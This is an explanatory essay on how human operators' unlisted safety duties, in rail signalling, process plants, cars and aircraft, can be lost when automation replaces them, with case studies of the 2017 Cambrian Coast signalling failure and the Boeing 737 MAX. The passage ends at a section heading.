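# Hidden safety duties: what human operators do for safety and what is lost when automation replaces them

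## Hazards, safety cases and the operator's part in them

A hidden safety duty is something an operator does that keeps a dangerous situation under control but is missing from the specification of the machine or software meant to replace them. These duties can be lost wherever automation takes over from people such as train drivers, pilots, or control-room staff in chemical and power plants. Engineers build the new system to perform the functions in its specification, so a duty that nobody wrote down stops being done when the operator leaves. Nobody may notice the loss until there is an accident.

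The vocabulary for discussing this comes from safety engineering, and a train leaving a station is enough to explain most of it.

### Hazards and safety cases

A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm if nothing intervenes. A train about to pull away with a passenger's coat caught in its doors is in such a state. The passenger is still unharmed, and will remain so if the doors reopen or the train stays where it is. A safeguard is anything that keeps a hazard from turning into harm, such as a sensor that detects the coat, an interlock that cuts power to the motors while a door is open, or a driver who looks along the train before moving off. Engineers keep a hazard log, a running list of hazards with their causes, safeguards and remaining risks.

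Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, sets conditions for trains with no staff on board in its *Goal-setting Principles for Railway Health and Safety* (2024). Such a train must be unable to leave a platform until no emergency alarm is outstanding, every door is closed, secured and clear of obstruction, and the detection system finds no obstacle beside the train or on the track ahead. If the detector trips while any part of the train is still in the platform, the train must make an emergency stop and an alarm must go off in the control room. No other train may enter until an authorised person has identified and recorded the cause. These departure conditions do not cover the direction in which the train sets off, which other parts of a train-control system handle. A driver would notice at once if a train set off the wrong way, as a driverless train did in Yokohama in 2019,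 when it ran backwards into a buffer stop.

The hazard log feeds into a safety case. The UK Ministry of Defence's guidance, ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), defines this as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use and environment. Wagner and Carlan (2024), in *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework*, divide it into claims, evidence, and the reasoning that connects them. A broad claim ("this train can leave platforms safely") is broken down into narrower ones until a test result or an analysis supports each directly. The reasoning is usually inductive, so the evidence supports the conclusion without proving it. Wagner and Carlan also distinguish a valid argument, whose premises would justify its conclusion if true, from a sound one, which is valid and has true premises. If a safety case relies on drivers to spot trapped coats but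 they cannot see the rear doors, its argument may be valid but is unsound.

A safety case involves people at several points. The minimum evidence under ASEMS includes proof that the project has met its procedural requirements and that staff in key roles were competent. When a project goes ahead with gaps in its evidence, it may limit how people use the equipment, and it then has to work out how to tell users about the limits and enforce them. Wagner and Carlan describe a similar approach for self-driving vehicles under development, where procedures that people must carry out can keep testing safe until the design has reduced a risk far enough. Some analyses go further and subtract a number from the estimated risk because they expect a person to respond, which is called human credit.

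### What an operator contributes

A safety duty is anything a person or machine does that keeps a hazard under control. It may consist of noticing, judging, acting or reporting, and a single incident can involve all four. For example, as the doors close, a train driver sees a man swaying near the platform edge, judges that he may fall, holds the train, and calls the control room so that the next driver comes in slowly.

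*Hidden roles of the train driver* (2011) reports three linked studies of metro drivers in Helsinki, which planned to run its metro without drivers from 2014. The studies found that drivers did much more than drive and work the doors. They anticipated, observed, interpreted and reacted to events around the train, and they were an important link between the other people who ran the metro. The paper warned that automation could harm service and safety if planners did not account for these roles. This was a forecast based on observing the work before automation, so the studies show what drivers did but not how much of it an automated system would have covered.

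The Office of Rail and Road also recognises that drivers do some things indirectly, simply by being present, such as noting track defects and severe weather or responding to how passengers behave. It expects whatever replaces the driver to do at least as well, but that comparison is possible only for duties that someone has listed.

A hidden duty is a safety duty that a person performs but that is missing from the specification of the system meant to replace them. The three kinds are assigned, assumed and unwritten duties.

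An assigned duty is one that the safety documents explicitly give to a person, usually through a procedure. It becomes hidden when the people specifying the new system overlook that procedure. For example, a rule book might tell the driver to walk through the train at the last station, before taking it to the depot, to check that nobody is asleep on board. A specification for automatic driving might cover the trip to the depot but leave out this check.

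An assumed duty is one that a safety analysis relies on without stating it as a requirement or testing whether people can perform it. For example, a train's door sensor may be unable to detect anything as thin as a bag strap. The analyst rates the remaining risk as low because drivers look back along the train anyway. But drivers have no written instruction to look for straps, and nobody has checked whether a strap is visible from the cab.

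An unwritten duty is a task that people perform but no safety document mentions. For example, a driver may feel the train lurch at the same spot three mornings in a row and call the track engineers.

Some kinds of duty are harder to find than others. A patient reader can find assigned duties in the procedures, and assumed duties by asking what each analysis takes for granted. Unwritten duties can be found only by watching operators at work or talking to them, and even then part of the skill may be tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot fully put into words.

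### The railway grades of automation

Railways use a standard scale from 0 to 4, the grade of automation (GoA), for how much of the work a technical system does. The standard's table of basic functions, which the Office of Rail and Road reproduces, shows whether staff or the system is responsible for each one. At GoA0 the driver runs the train on sight. GoA1 adds what *Investigating Human Error Within GoA-2 Metro Lines* (Hunter and McDermid, 2022) describes as essentially limiters, which stop the driver from speeding.

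The sources disagree about who controls the train's speed at GoA2. The regulator's copy of the table leaves acceleration and braking with staff at that grade. In the European Union Agency for Railways' *The Changing Role of Staff in Automated Railway Operation*, Niels Brandenburger of the German Aerospace Center describes automatic speed adjustment as what GoA2 adds. His account fits practice on such lines, where the driver starts the train and it then drives itself to the next stop.

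| Grade | What passes to the system | What staff still do |
|---|---|---|
| GoA0, on-sight | Some control of the points | Everything else, including keeping a safe distance from other trains |
| GoA1, non-automated | Safe routes and separation between trains; part of the supervision of speed | Drive, watch the track, work the doors, check that it is safe to start, handle emergencies |
| GoA2, semi-automated | Safe speed; acceleration and braking | Watch the track from the cab, work the doors, check that it is safe to start, handle emergencies |
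| GoA3, driverless | Avoiding obstacles and people on the track; on some lines also the doors and starting checks | An attendant on board handles emergencies and, on other lines, the doors and starting checks |
| GoA4, unattended | Doors and starting checks on every line; putting trains into and out of service; supervising their condition | Control-centre staff may share the handling of emergencies |

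London's Docklands Light Railway, which opened in 1987, corresponds roughly to GoA3. The Glasgow Subway began in the nineteenth century with drivers doing everything, and its current upgrade is meant to make GoA4 possible, with barriers along the platform edges.

A change of grade affects people's jobs in more ways than the scale's list of functions shows. Dressler, Holmgren and colleagues (2026), in *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report*, compared the driver's tasks at GoA1 and GoA2 in a desk study based on a Swedish line. At GoA2 the driver's role shifted towards supervising the automation, with more exposure to boredom, fatigue and loss of skill. In their Dutch simulation, the workload of traffic and network controllers rose because information from the automatic trains did not fit the controllers' existing software and procedures. Brandenburger's early results in the European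 Union Agency for Railways paper suggest that staff who supervise GoA3 or GoA4 trains remotely have a more balanced workload and less fatigue than GoA2 drivers. If these results hold up, driving at GoA2 may be harder on people than either driving at GoA1 or supervising GoA3 and GoA4 trains remotely.

### Who does what: Fitts and Bainbridge

The question of how to share work between people and machines arose before computers made it pressing. In 1951 a group of ten psychologists under Paul Fitts of Ohio State University advised a US government board on the future of air traffic control. Their report, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951), listed what people and machines each did better. People were better at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, remembering large amounts for a long time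 and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding fast, applying force smoothly, doing repetitive work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, deduction and calculation, and doing many things at once.

The psychologists qualified the list because nobody could foresee what machines engineers might build. They also thought that people make poor monitors, and suggested that machines should monitor people instead of the reverse. Later engineers often treated the list as a rule for assigning tasks, which Fitts came to regret. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) reports that in 1962 he called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading". Some critics reject the whole approach, arguing that giving a task to a machine changes the work left to people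 and creates new weaknesses. De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a description of what designers do, which is to give routine tasks to machines and leave diagnosis, planning and decisions to people. Individual entries have become outdated, and by 2011 de Winter and Dodou could already name chess, face recognition and lip-reading as things computers did better under some conditions.

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) wrote that designers may see the operator as unreliable and try to remove him, yet they leave him the tasks that they cannot think how to automate. He ends up with "an arbitrary collection of tasks" and little support for doing them. In the process plants she had in mind, his remaining jobs were to watch the automatic controls and take over when they failed.

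Monitoring an automatic system and taking over from it both need knowledge that comes from running the plant by hand, and manual skill fades without use. Operators who controlled a plant manually might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Somebody who has to take over from an automatic system in a hurry has had no such preparation. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates the point that an unskilled monitor would not know what to look for. Automatic control can also disguise a fault by compensating for it until it is too late to recover.

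The tasks left to people also tend to be the ones that nobody has described well, largely because an engineer needs an exact description of a task to automate it. De Winter and Dodou quote the psychologist James Reason, who saw it as a paradox that a task somebody can describe exactly should go to a machine, while any other task has to rely on the ill-defined flexibility of a human being.

While a person does the work, there is also little pressure to describe it better. Bainbridge pointed out that procedures cannot cover every possibility, so designers train operators to follow instructions and then expect them to fill the gaps. The resulting descriptions can be thin. The railway table gives working the doors its own row but uses a single row for diagnosing faults, detecting fire, smoke and derailment, and managing emergency calls and evacuations. In the European Union Agency for Railways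 paper, Brandenburger puts the difficult remainder of mainline automation at 20 to 30 percent, as a rule of thumb. It includes malfunctions that are hard to diagnose, bad weather, and sports fans who force the doors open. A later project to automate this remainder starts from the one-row description.

### Error, complacency and blame

Human error means that somebody did the wrong thing or failed to do the right one. When a hidden duty is lost, the operator has made no such error. The driver who phones to report that the track made his train lurch may do so faultlessly for thirty years. The mistake is leaving that duty out of the specification for the system that replaces him, and the harm comes after he has gone.

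Complacency is easier to confuse with a hidden duty. A complacent operator is still at work but has stopped paying attention because the automation has been reliable. Bainbridge expected this of anyone watching controls that had worked acceptably for a long time. She also cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not monitor a display effectively for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. If a safety analysis relies on unbroken attention for a whole shift, it assumes a duty that nobody can perform, and calling the resulting lapse complacency blames the operator for the analyst's mistake.

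*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) is about misplaced blame. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the technology's reputation. One of the paper's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. Backup pipes were useless because somebody had left valves closed after a test two days earlier, and no indicator in the control room showed this. The operators couldn't read the amount of cooling water directly and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the remaining pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted.

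Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline attributing the accident mainly to human error. The presidential commission wrote that the equipment was good enough to have kept it a minor incident "except for human failures", but it also recommended more attention to how control rooms present information. Elish accepts that the operators made things worse, but objects that the blame fell on them and not on the interface designers, the plant's managers or the regulators.

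A moral crumple zone exists only where a person is close enough to the machine to take the blame, but a hidden duty can be lost even when nobody is left in the cab. Both can occur in the same case, as they did in that control room. The design relied on the operators to work out the water level from indirect signs, which was an assumed duty, and they took the blame when they got it wrong.

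## How a safety case assigns a hazard to a person

Engineers prefer to remove a hazard through design or, failing that, to control it with a device. Some hazards remain after both, and engineers must still record in the hazard log how each one is controlled. Often the control is an instruction to a person. Once the instruction exists, they record the hazard as closed, and the person has an assigned duty.

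### From the supplier's hazard log to the driver's rule book

European railways follow the standard EN 50129 for electronic signalling. NEN's *Railway applications* (2018), the Dutch issue of the 2018 edition, requires a project to keep a hazard log. UNISIG's *ETCS Hazard Log* (2022), which a group of signalling manufacturers maintains for the European Train Control System, is 279 pages long.

When a product cannot fully meet a safety requirement by itself, its supplier must write a safety-related application condition, a rule that somebody else has to follow for the product to be safe. An axle counter, for example, counts the wheels entering and leaving a section of track. If the counts match, the signalling shows the section as clear. A power cut wipes the count, so a careful designer makes the counter report "occupied" when it restarts. Somebody then has to reset it. If a train is standing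 in the section at that moment, the signalling will show the track as clear and may let a second train in.

The supplier's engineers can make an accidental reset harder, but they cannot remove the hazard, because the counter has no other way of detecting a train. They therefore write a condition. The standard includes a template, which they might fill in like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | AC-017 |
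| Title | First train after a reset |
| Origin | Hazard analysis of the reset function |
| Hazard | Signalling shows an occupied section as clear |
| Receiver | Railway operator |
| Text | After a reset, the first train must go through the section slowly enough for the driver to stop short of anything on the track |
| Verification | Rule in the operator's rule book; driver training records |

The standard requires each condition to have its own identifier, a named receiver and a link to at least one hazard. If nobody can name the hazard, either the rule is not a safety condition or the hazard analysis has a gap. The receiver must be able to understand the text without opening another document, and an auditor must be able to check it.

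The supplier sells the counter, along with the condition, to the company building the signalling for a line. That company can close the condition with evidence that its design satisfies it, for example by installing a second, independent train detector. If it decides against the expense, it passes the condition on to the railway. The transfers end there, because the standard requires any condition that matters for continued safe operation to reach the people who operate or maintain the system.

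The railway might turn the condition into a procedure, such as a rule that the first train goes slowly. It might add a training requirement, so that drivers practise judging a safe speed, or a condition of use, such as keeping this type of counter off lines with sharp curves where drivers cannot see far ahead. Once the rule is printed and the drivers are trained, the log entry is marked "closed", even though the hazard returns after every power cut and a driver has to control it each time.

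The safety case makes this dependence explicit. Under EN 50129, it concludes that the system is adequately safe "subject to compliance with the specified application conditions". If drivers do not slow down after a reset, one premise of the safety argument does not hold.

The standard also warns that suppliers commonly write conditions that a better design would have made unnecessary, that users cannot understand, or that nobody could reasonably apply. Sometimes everyone believes a condition is in force when nobody has implemented it. On the Cambrian line in Wales in 2017, signallers were supposed to make a check that their equipment did not let them make effectively. Products meant for many railways tend to need more conditions, because the supplier does not know how customers will use them. Testing can also add conditions. If a test result differs from what the engineers expected, their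 report must record any condition that follows, so a shortfall they discover late in a project can become an instruction to a driver.

A supplier need not write a condition for a hazard if general laws or standards for using the product already deal with it. This exemption is sensible because the railway must obey the law anyway, but it can hide a driver's safety duties. For example, a general rule requiring drivers to watch the track can control a hazard without appearing in any list of conditions. Someone who used the list to specify the driver's replacement would miss that duty.

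Even a listed duty can be lost. The standard requires every proposed change, including removing the driver, to be assessed against the safety documents. But suppose the rule book has kept the instruction about the first train and dropped the reference to AC-017. The people who specify the driverless train might require only that it obey the signals, which would show a clear track after a reset. The slow first run would then be a hidden duty, although it began as a numbered written condition.

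A new edition of the standard came out in May 2026, and BSI's *Railway Application* (2026) gives 31 May 2029 as the date Britain withdraws the old one. The main changes it lists are in areas such as testing, software tools, cybersecurity and insulation. The 2024 draft of CENELEC's *Railway Application* (2026) kept the clause on application conditions. It also defined a function as something that people or technical means can perform, so a safety function may still depend on a person.

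### A number for the operator in process plants

Chemical and oil companies go further and put a number on the person. Their usual method is layer of protection analysis. Chambers (2016), in *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis*, describes it from the viewpoint of an engineer at Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates these plants. The analyst begins with an initiating event, such as a failed level control that lets a vessel overfill, and estimates how often it happens. Each safeguard then gets a probability of failure on demand, and the analyst multiplies:

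f = f₀ × P₁ × P₂ × … × Pₙ

Here f₀ is the frequency of the initiating event, each P is the probability that one safeguard fails when needed, and f is how often the event occurs and all the safeguards fail. The analyst compares f with a target, and if f is too high, the plant needs another safeguard. *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020) explains how to convert the missing risk reduction into the required probability of failure on demand for an automatic safety system.

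HSE gives 0.1 as the typical probability that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action. Exceptional care with alarms, instructions and training might lower this to 0.01 at best. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* allows a company to claim that an alarm answered by an operator reduces risk by a factor of up to 10, which corresponds to the same 0.1 probability of failure. If the company claims more, the whole arrangement, including the operator, counts as a safety instrumented system and must meet stricter engineering standards.

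Suppose the level control fails 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years. An alarm sounds, and the operator fails to stop the flow with probability 0.1. If the operator fails, a relief valve fails to open with probability 0.01. The vessel therefore ruptures 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 times a year, or once in 10,000 years. Without the operator, it would rupture 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 times a year, or once in 1,000 years.

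This difference affects what the company has to buy. Suppose its target is 0.000002 ruptures a year, or one in 500,000 years, and it plans to meet that target by adding an automatic shut-off. The required safety integrity level (SIL) depends on how often the shut-off is allowed to fail. SIL 1 covers failure probabilities from 0.1 down to 0.01, and SIL 2 covers those from 0.01 down to 0.001.

| | With the operator | Without the operator |
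|---|---|---|
| Ruptures a year before adding the shut-off | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| Highest allowed probability that the shut-off fails | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| Grade of shut-off needed | SIL 1 | SIL 2 |

Crediting the operator let the company use a SIL 1 shut-off instead of a SIL 2 one. If the company later removes the operator without adding another safeguard and keeps the SIL 1 shut-off, it can expect 0.00002 ruptures a year, ten times its target, even though the shut-off works as well as before.

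Chambers's 2016 talk gives three conditions a company must meet to claim the credit: independence, effectiveness and evidence that an auditor can check. A safeguard is effective if it can stop the accident without help from any other safeguard. For a person, this means completing the whole sequence of "detect – think – do", but companies often claim credit after considering only whether the operator would detect the problem. HSE also refuses the credit if the operator depends on the ordinary control system's sensor and alarm, uses a valve that belongs to another safeguard, or has competing demands on their time.

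The formula multiplies the probabilities, which is valid only if the failures are independent. Suppose that half the level-control failures come from a faulty sensor that also feeds the alarm. In these common-cause failures, the alarm stays silent and even a skilled operator cannot help, which gives 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 ruptures a year. The other half add 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00005. The total is 0.00055, five and a half times the original figure.

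When a company relies on an alarm for more than the tenfold reduction, HSE's guidance on control systems lists further requirements. The alarm must be separate from the process control system, unless that system meets the same safety standard. It must stand out from other alarms and stay in view while it is active. The operator needs training and a written response that is simple, obvious and always the same. The company must also state and verify the operator workload it assumes. A company that met these requirements would have specified much of the operator's duty.

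Many calculations fall short of that standard. Chambers reports that analysts rarely carried out a task analysis, and that they borrowed error rates from unsuitable settings and assessed the operator without the equipment he uses. For example, if the operator fails with probability 0.1 and his sensor, alarm panel and valve together fail with probability 0.05, all of them work 0.9 × 0.95 = 85.5 percent of the time. The combined probability of failure is 0.145, so the risk falls by a factor of about seven, instead of the ten calculated for the operator alone. Chambers also says that wrong assumptions about operators' roles and performance were a significant source of error, partly because teams did the analysis at a desk and lacked people with the right experience. These are one engineer's observations, without counts, but he belonged to the group that assessed every such study from Britain's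 bulk fuel storage sector after the Buncefield explosion of 2005.

The fuel depots also show why it is hard to treat an operator as an independent safeguard. Before the Buncefield explosion, one operator might work out how much room a tank had left, direct fuel into it, watch it fill and stop the flow. The same operator was also supposed to check the levels and answer the alarms. An operator who misjudged the space in the tank might rely on the same wrong figure when checking the level. Afterwards, operators kept these tasks, but the depots added an electromechanical device as a last layer of protection.

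The calculation also treats a person like a piece of hardware that somebody tests regularly. For a device whose faults stay hidden until the next test, Chambers gives the average probability of failure on demand as

P = λT / 2

where λ is the number of dangerous hidden failures a year and T is the number of years between tests. A relief valve with 0.02 such failures a year and an annual test scores 0.01, the figure in the example above. For an operator, analysts simply substitute an estimated error probability. Chambers asks how anyone can tell whether an operator still performs as well as the original estimate, and has no ready answer. If nobody checks whether the operator can respond in time, the 0.1 in the worksheet is an assumed duty.

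### A grade for the driver, and an assumption about the pilot

Carmakers express the driver's contribution as a grade. Under ISO 26262, the safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, engineers rate each hazardous malfunction for severity (how badly it could hurt someone), exposure (how often the car is in a situation where it matters) and controllability (whether the driver or other people nearby can avoid the harm). The three ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level from A to D, with D the strictest. This is a different scale from the SILs in process plants. When severity and exposure are both at their highest, controllability alone decides the grade:

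| Controllability | Share of people able to avoid harm | Required grade |
|---|---|---|
| C1, simple | 99 percent or more | B |
| C2, normal | 90 to 99 percent | C |
| C3, difficult or impossible | Less than 90 percent | D |

In the full table, the grade depends on the sum of three scores, which are severity (1 to 3), exposure (1 to 4) and controllability (1 to 3). A sum of 10 gives grade D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Below 7, ordinary quality management is enough. Each one-point change in controllability therefore raises or lowers the result by one grade.

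A lower grade lets the manufacturer build a less fault-tolerant part. One of the standard's hardware targets is a minimum share of possible failures, weighted by how often they occur, that cannot cause the hazard on their own. The minimum is 90 percent for grade B, 97 percent for C and 99 percent for D. A part that just meets the target for B may therefore have ten times the share of dangerous single failures that D allows. The carmaker accepts this because it expects a driver to cope with most of these failures.

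The worksheet for a process plant lists the operator on a separate line, so an engineer can delete that line and repeat the calculation. For a car, the judgement about the driver is included in a letter grade and not shown separately. A company that makes a brake component may know that it has to meet grade B without knowing that the grade assumes a driver who can press hard on the pedal.

Aircraft certification gives pilots credit in another way, when analysts classify failures by their effect. The worse the effect, the rarer the failure has to be. European and American guidance commonly allows a major failure about once in 100,000 flight hours and a catastrophic one about once in a billion. The classification can depend on what the pilots do. When an autopilot suddenly banks the aircraft, the failure may count as major if the pilots can disconnect the autopilot in time, but it may be catastrophic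 if they cannot, and the permitted rate is then 10,000 times lower.

Under the guidance, analysts may assume that pilots will respond correctly if the response allows enough time, needs no exceptional skill or strength, and does not interfere with other safety tasks. This effectively sets the pilots' probability of failure at zero, which is more generous than the 0.1 assumed for a plant operator. Boeing's assumptions about how quickly pilots would respond were a factor in the 737 MAX accidents.

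### Koopman's implicit controllability pitfall

If the carmaker then removes the driver, every grade that relied on him loses part of its justification. *The Implicit Controllability Pitfall for autonomous system safety* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019), a post on the website of the engineer Philip Koopman, describes this problem for self-driving cars. A conventional car passes its safety analysis on the assumption that a competent driver will deal with certain malfunctions. When a developer adds self-driving equipment and removes the driver, the car's parts still comply with their grades, but the automation now has to do everything the analysis expected of the driver. A developer who cannot see the original analysis may have no practical way of finding out what the driver was expected to do.

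A part with the highest severity and exposure ratings may need to meet only grade B because nearly every driver could control its failure. If automation replaces the driver and nothing takes over the driver's response, controllability falls from C1 to C3 and the part needs to meet grade D. The same unaltered part is then two grades below the requirement.

Koopman, Kane and Black had come across several examples, some at first hand, of what drivers are assumed to do. A driver may be expected to press harder on the brake pedal when the power assistance fails, or pump the brakes when the anti-lock system times out after prolonged use on a slippery road. The driver may also be expected to keep control after a tyre bursts, try to counter an engine that accelerates by itself, find a way to the roadside after debris smashes the windscreen, or steer to a stop by starlight when the headlights fail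 at speed. These examples make the mechanism plausible, but they do not show how many driverless cars have such gaps.

A developer of self-driving cars could object that the problem is smaller than it looks. A computer can respond to a burst tyre faster than a person, and it may respond better than most drivers. If it does, a part with grade B still deserves that grade. Parts that already had the worst controllability rating never relied much on the driver. ISO 26262 also gives credit for the reactions of other people, such as a pedestrian who jumps out of the way, and those people will still be there. A company designing a driverless car from scratch could even rate every malfunction as uncontrollable and build the parts accordingly.

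Much of this is right, and it narrows the claim. Removing the driver removes the reason for a part's grade, but the part may still be good enough. Somebody has to show that it is, and a fast computer is no help with a fault that its designers never programmed it to handle. An electrical fault that puts out the headlights could also disable the computer that is supposed to respond, whereas it would not disable a human driver. Koopman, Kane and Black accept that automation can take the driver's place, provided that the developer assesses whether it can supply the control that the original design assumed. Otherwise the developer needs a different safety argument. Rating every malfunction as uncontrollable would avoid the pitfall, but it would require parts that meet stricter standards throughout the car, and it comes too late for a developer who fits a self-driving kit to an existing model.

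If the original assumptions are unavailable, Koopman, Kane and Black recommend using two methods together. In the first, engineers go through the car's components and safety functions, asking how each could fail and whether the automation could respond safely. In the second, they treat every defect reported in comparable production cars as a possible failure in their own car, including long braking delays and a drivetrain that reports the opposite of the car's actual direction. The component analysis leaves the team guessing whether the conventional car can handle its worst failures without help, and defect reports cover only failures that have already happened and been reported.

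Someone also has to take responsibility for the driver's former duties. Ryan Conmy, Porter and Habli (2023), in *Safety engineering, role responsibility and lessons from the Uber ATG Tempe Accident*, point out that without an operator, design decisions affect safety in use more directly, yet safety cases usually leave responsibility implicit. They compared a common type of diagram of causes and safeguards with the findings on the fatal crash of an Uber test car in Arizona, and found that the diagram did not specify several of the roles and causes involved. They propose a safety case that names the roles explicitly. This would help assign each known duty to someone, but the safety case would still omit any driver's response that no analyst had thought of.

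Drivers and pilots also decide whether to set out. Koopman and Widen (2024) observe in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that a safety case often relies on a person's judgement to keep within the environment it covers. For example, pilots are expected to avoid extreme weather. A driverless car has to refuse a journey that would take it outside that environment, and respond safely if conditions change on the way. Correcting the grade of every component would not supply that judgement, because the person used it when nothing in the vehicle had failed.

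## When the assigned duty cannot be carried out

A written duty controls a hazard only if the person assigned it can perform it when the hazard arises. Signallers in Wales, airline pilots in Indonesia and Ethiopia, and refinery operators at Milford Haven all had duties that seemed reasonable as written, but their equipment gave them false or confusing information when they needed to act.

### The Cambrian Coast line, 2017

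The Cambrian lines run from Shrewsbury in England to the Welsh coast, and since 2011 they have worked without lineside signals. A computer called the radio block centre, housed in the control centre at Machynlleth, sends each train permission to proceed and a maximum speed. The driver sees both on a screen in the cab, and equipment on the train supervises the speed. In October 2017 seven temporary speed restrictions were in force, all to give people at level crossings enough time to see a train coming.

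The radio block centre kept the permanent speed limits in memory that survives a restart, but kept the temporary ones in volatile memory, which a restart wipes. It restarted itself 10 to 12 times a year, as a safe response to situations its programmers had not foreseen. After each restart, GEST, a separate system that the signallers used to enter the temporary limits, automatically sent it a new copy of them.

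European requirements set SIL 4 for keeping trains to the permitted speed, but the supplier, Ansaldo STS, had designed GEST only to SIL 2. The designers relied on a human check to make up the difference, according to RAIB's accident report, *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019). After every restart, a signaller had to compare the restrictions on the GEST screen with a printed list kept beside it and, if they matched, click an icon to let trains run again. The user manual set out this check, so it was an assigned duty.

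Just after 23:00 on 19 October, the radio block centre restarted because a train had requested a stretch of track that the system had already given to another. This time GEST did not send the restrictions. Its screen still showed all seven with green flags, which were supposed to show that the radio block centre held the right data. The staff followed their usual process and let trains run again at about 23:19.

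One fault had caused both the missing data and the false display. The GEST software ran as several threads, small programs that work side by side. One of them, the Operation thread, sent restrictions to the radio block centre. It also compared the restrictions held there with those the signallers had entered, and sent the result to the screen. The thread had stopped, probably because of a corrupted database entry. The radio block centre therefore received no restrictions, and the screen kept displaying the flags from before the restart. The icon for releasing trains should have stayed disabled, but the same fault left it active. Alarms monitored the data links on either side of the thread, and both links still worked, but nothing monitored the thread itself.

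This was a common-cause failure. Even a signaller who compared the screen with the list without error would have found that they matched, so the check did not reduce the risk from this fault, however much credit an analyst might have given the human check.

The fault did produce a few signs. An error message would have appeared briefly on a terminal in an equipment room where nobody normally worked, and neither the staff's training nor the manual explained it. The flags normally turn red, disappear and come back one at a time as each restriction loads, but with the thread stopped they would all have returned at once, already green. Nobody had asked the signallers to watch for this. If a signaller had tried to enter a new restriction by hand, the attempt would have failed with an error, so a check that required signallers to do something to the system could have exposed a fault that they could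 not find by looking at the screen.

#### How the designers missed the shared fault

The designers knew that the check mattered. Their specifications required the screen to show the actual state of the restrictions at all times, and one safety requirement was that the displayed data must always agree with the data in the radio block centre. But no written requirement specified that the information for the check had to travel by a different route from the upload. Ansaldo's engineers in France wrote the software specification, and colleagues in Spain developed and validated the software. RAIB thought the team in Spain probably did not know that separate routes were necessary. The test of the screen would not have revealed a stopped thread.

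Outside reviewers missed the problem too. The independent safety assessor asked for evidence that the version of GEST on which the Welsh one was based had been fully assessed. Ansaldo replied that the product had no safety case because its French customer had not required one, and instead supplied the French railway's own review, which the assessor accepted. Network Rail, which owns the line, reviewed the specifications but did not notice that they lacked a requirement for separate routes.

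The French customer was building a high-speed line east of Paris, where track maintenance staff would enter the restrictions from a terminal some distance from the signallers. With volatile memory, the signallers would have had to ask the maintenance staff to check and release the system after every restart. To avoid this, the project changed the radio block centre to keep temporary restrictions in non-volatile memory, so a restart no longer erased them and nobody had to check that they had come back. The change also removed a danger that no one had yet recognised, which came from a stopped thread.

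Ansaldo could have removed the hazard by making the same change in Wales, even after the line had opened. It told the investigators that it had not considered this necessary because the signallers were already checking the screen.

#### The fourth driver's report

Trains started running at 07:17 the next morning. The drivers of the first three trains over the affected line reported nothing. At about 10:02 the fourth train ran through a 30 km/h restriction near Barmouth at roughly 80 km/h, but nobody was hurt. Its driver then reported a fault with the information on his screen, and a technician found that no train was receiving the restrictions.

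Making that report was an assigned duty. The railway Rule Book requires drivers to learn about temporary restrictions from a weekly notice. They must report a missing trackside sign or, on the Cambrian lines, a restriction that does not appear on the cab screen.

However, the safety argument for the line did not rely on this duty. On a conventional line, safety at a temporary restriction depends partly on the driver remembering it, with help from signs and a warning sound in the cab. On the Cambrian lines, the screen and automatic speed supervision were meant to be enough by themselves. RAIB called the other three drivers' silence undesirable but made no recommendation about it, because their help would not have been necessary if the equipment had met SIL 4. It added that staff rely heavily on the screen, and that this reliance may override what they remember from the notice.

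An engineer who specified a driverless train from the line's safety argument alone would therefore leave out the comparison with the weekly notice, and it would become a hidden duty. The comparison was a weak safeguard that day, because only one of the four drivers reported the fault, and only after his train had passed through the restriction too fast. Four drivers are too few to estimate how often the duty works. But the report protected later trains, because signallers and drivers switched to verbal and written instructions until the system worked again.

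The control centre then began requiring staff to enter every restriction by hand after a restart and send a test train along the line. Later, staff triggered a second restart themselves and verified the upload with a data logger, so they no longer depended on the GEST screen alone. The permanent repair, the same one used on the French line, was to store restrictions in non-volatile memory. Stewart (2024), writing for the Office of Rail and Road, reported that the Cambrian system had done this since May 2022.

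### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

The signallers' screen made their written instruction useless. Boeing relied on 737 MAX pilots to recognise a malfunction quickly, but tested them without most of the warnings that would accompany it.

The MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) was already high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. When the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, a high reading from either of two sensors could make MCAS push the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the high reading continued, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later.

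#### What Boeing expected of the pilots

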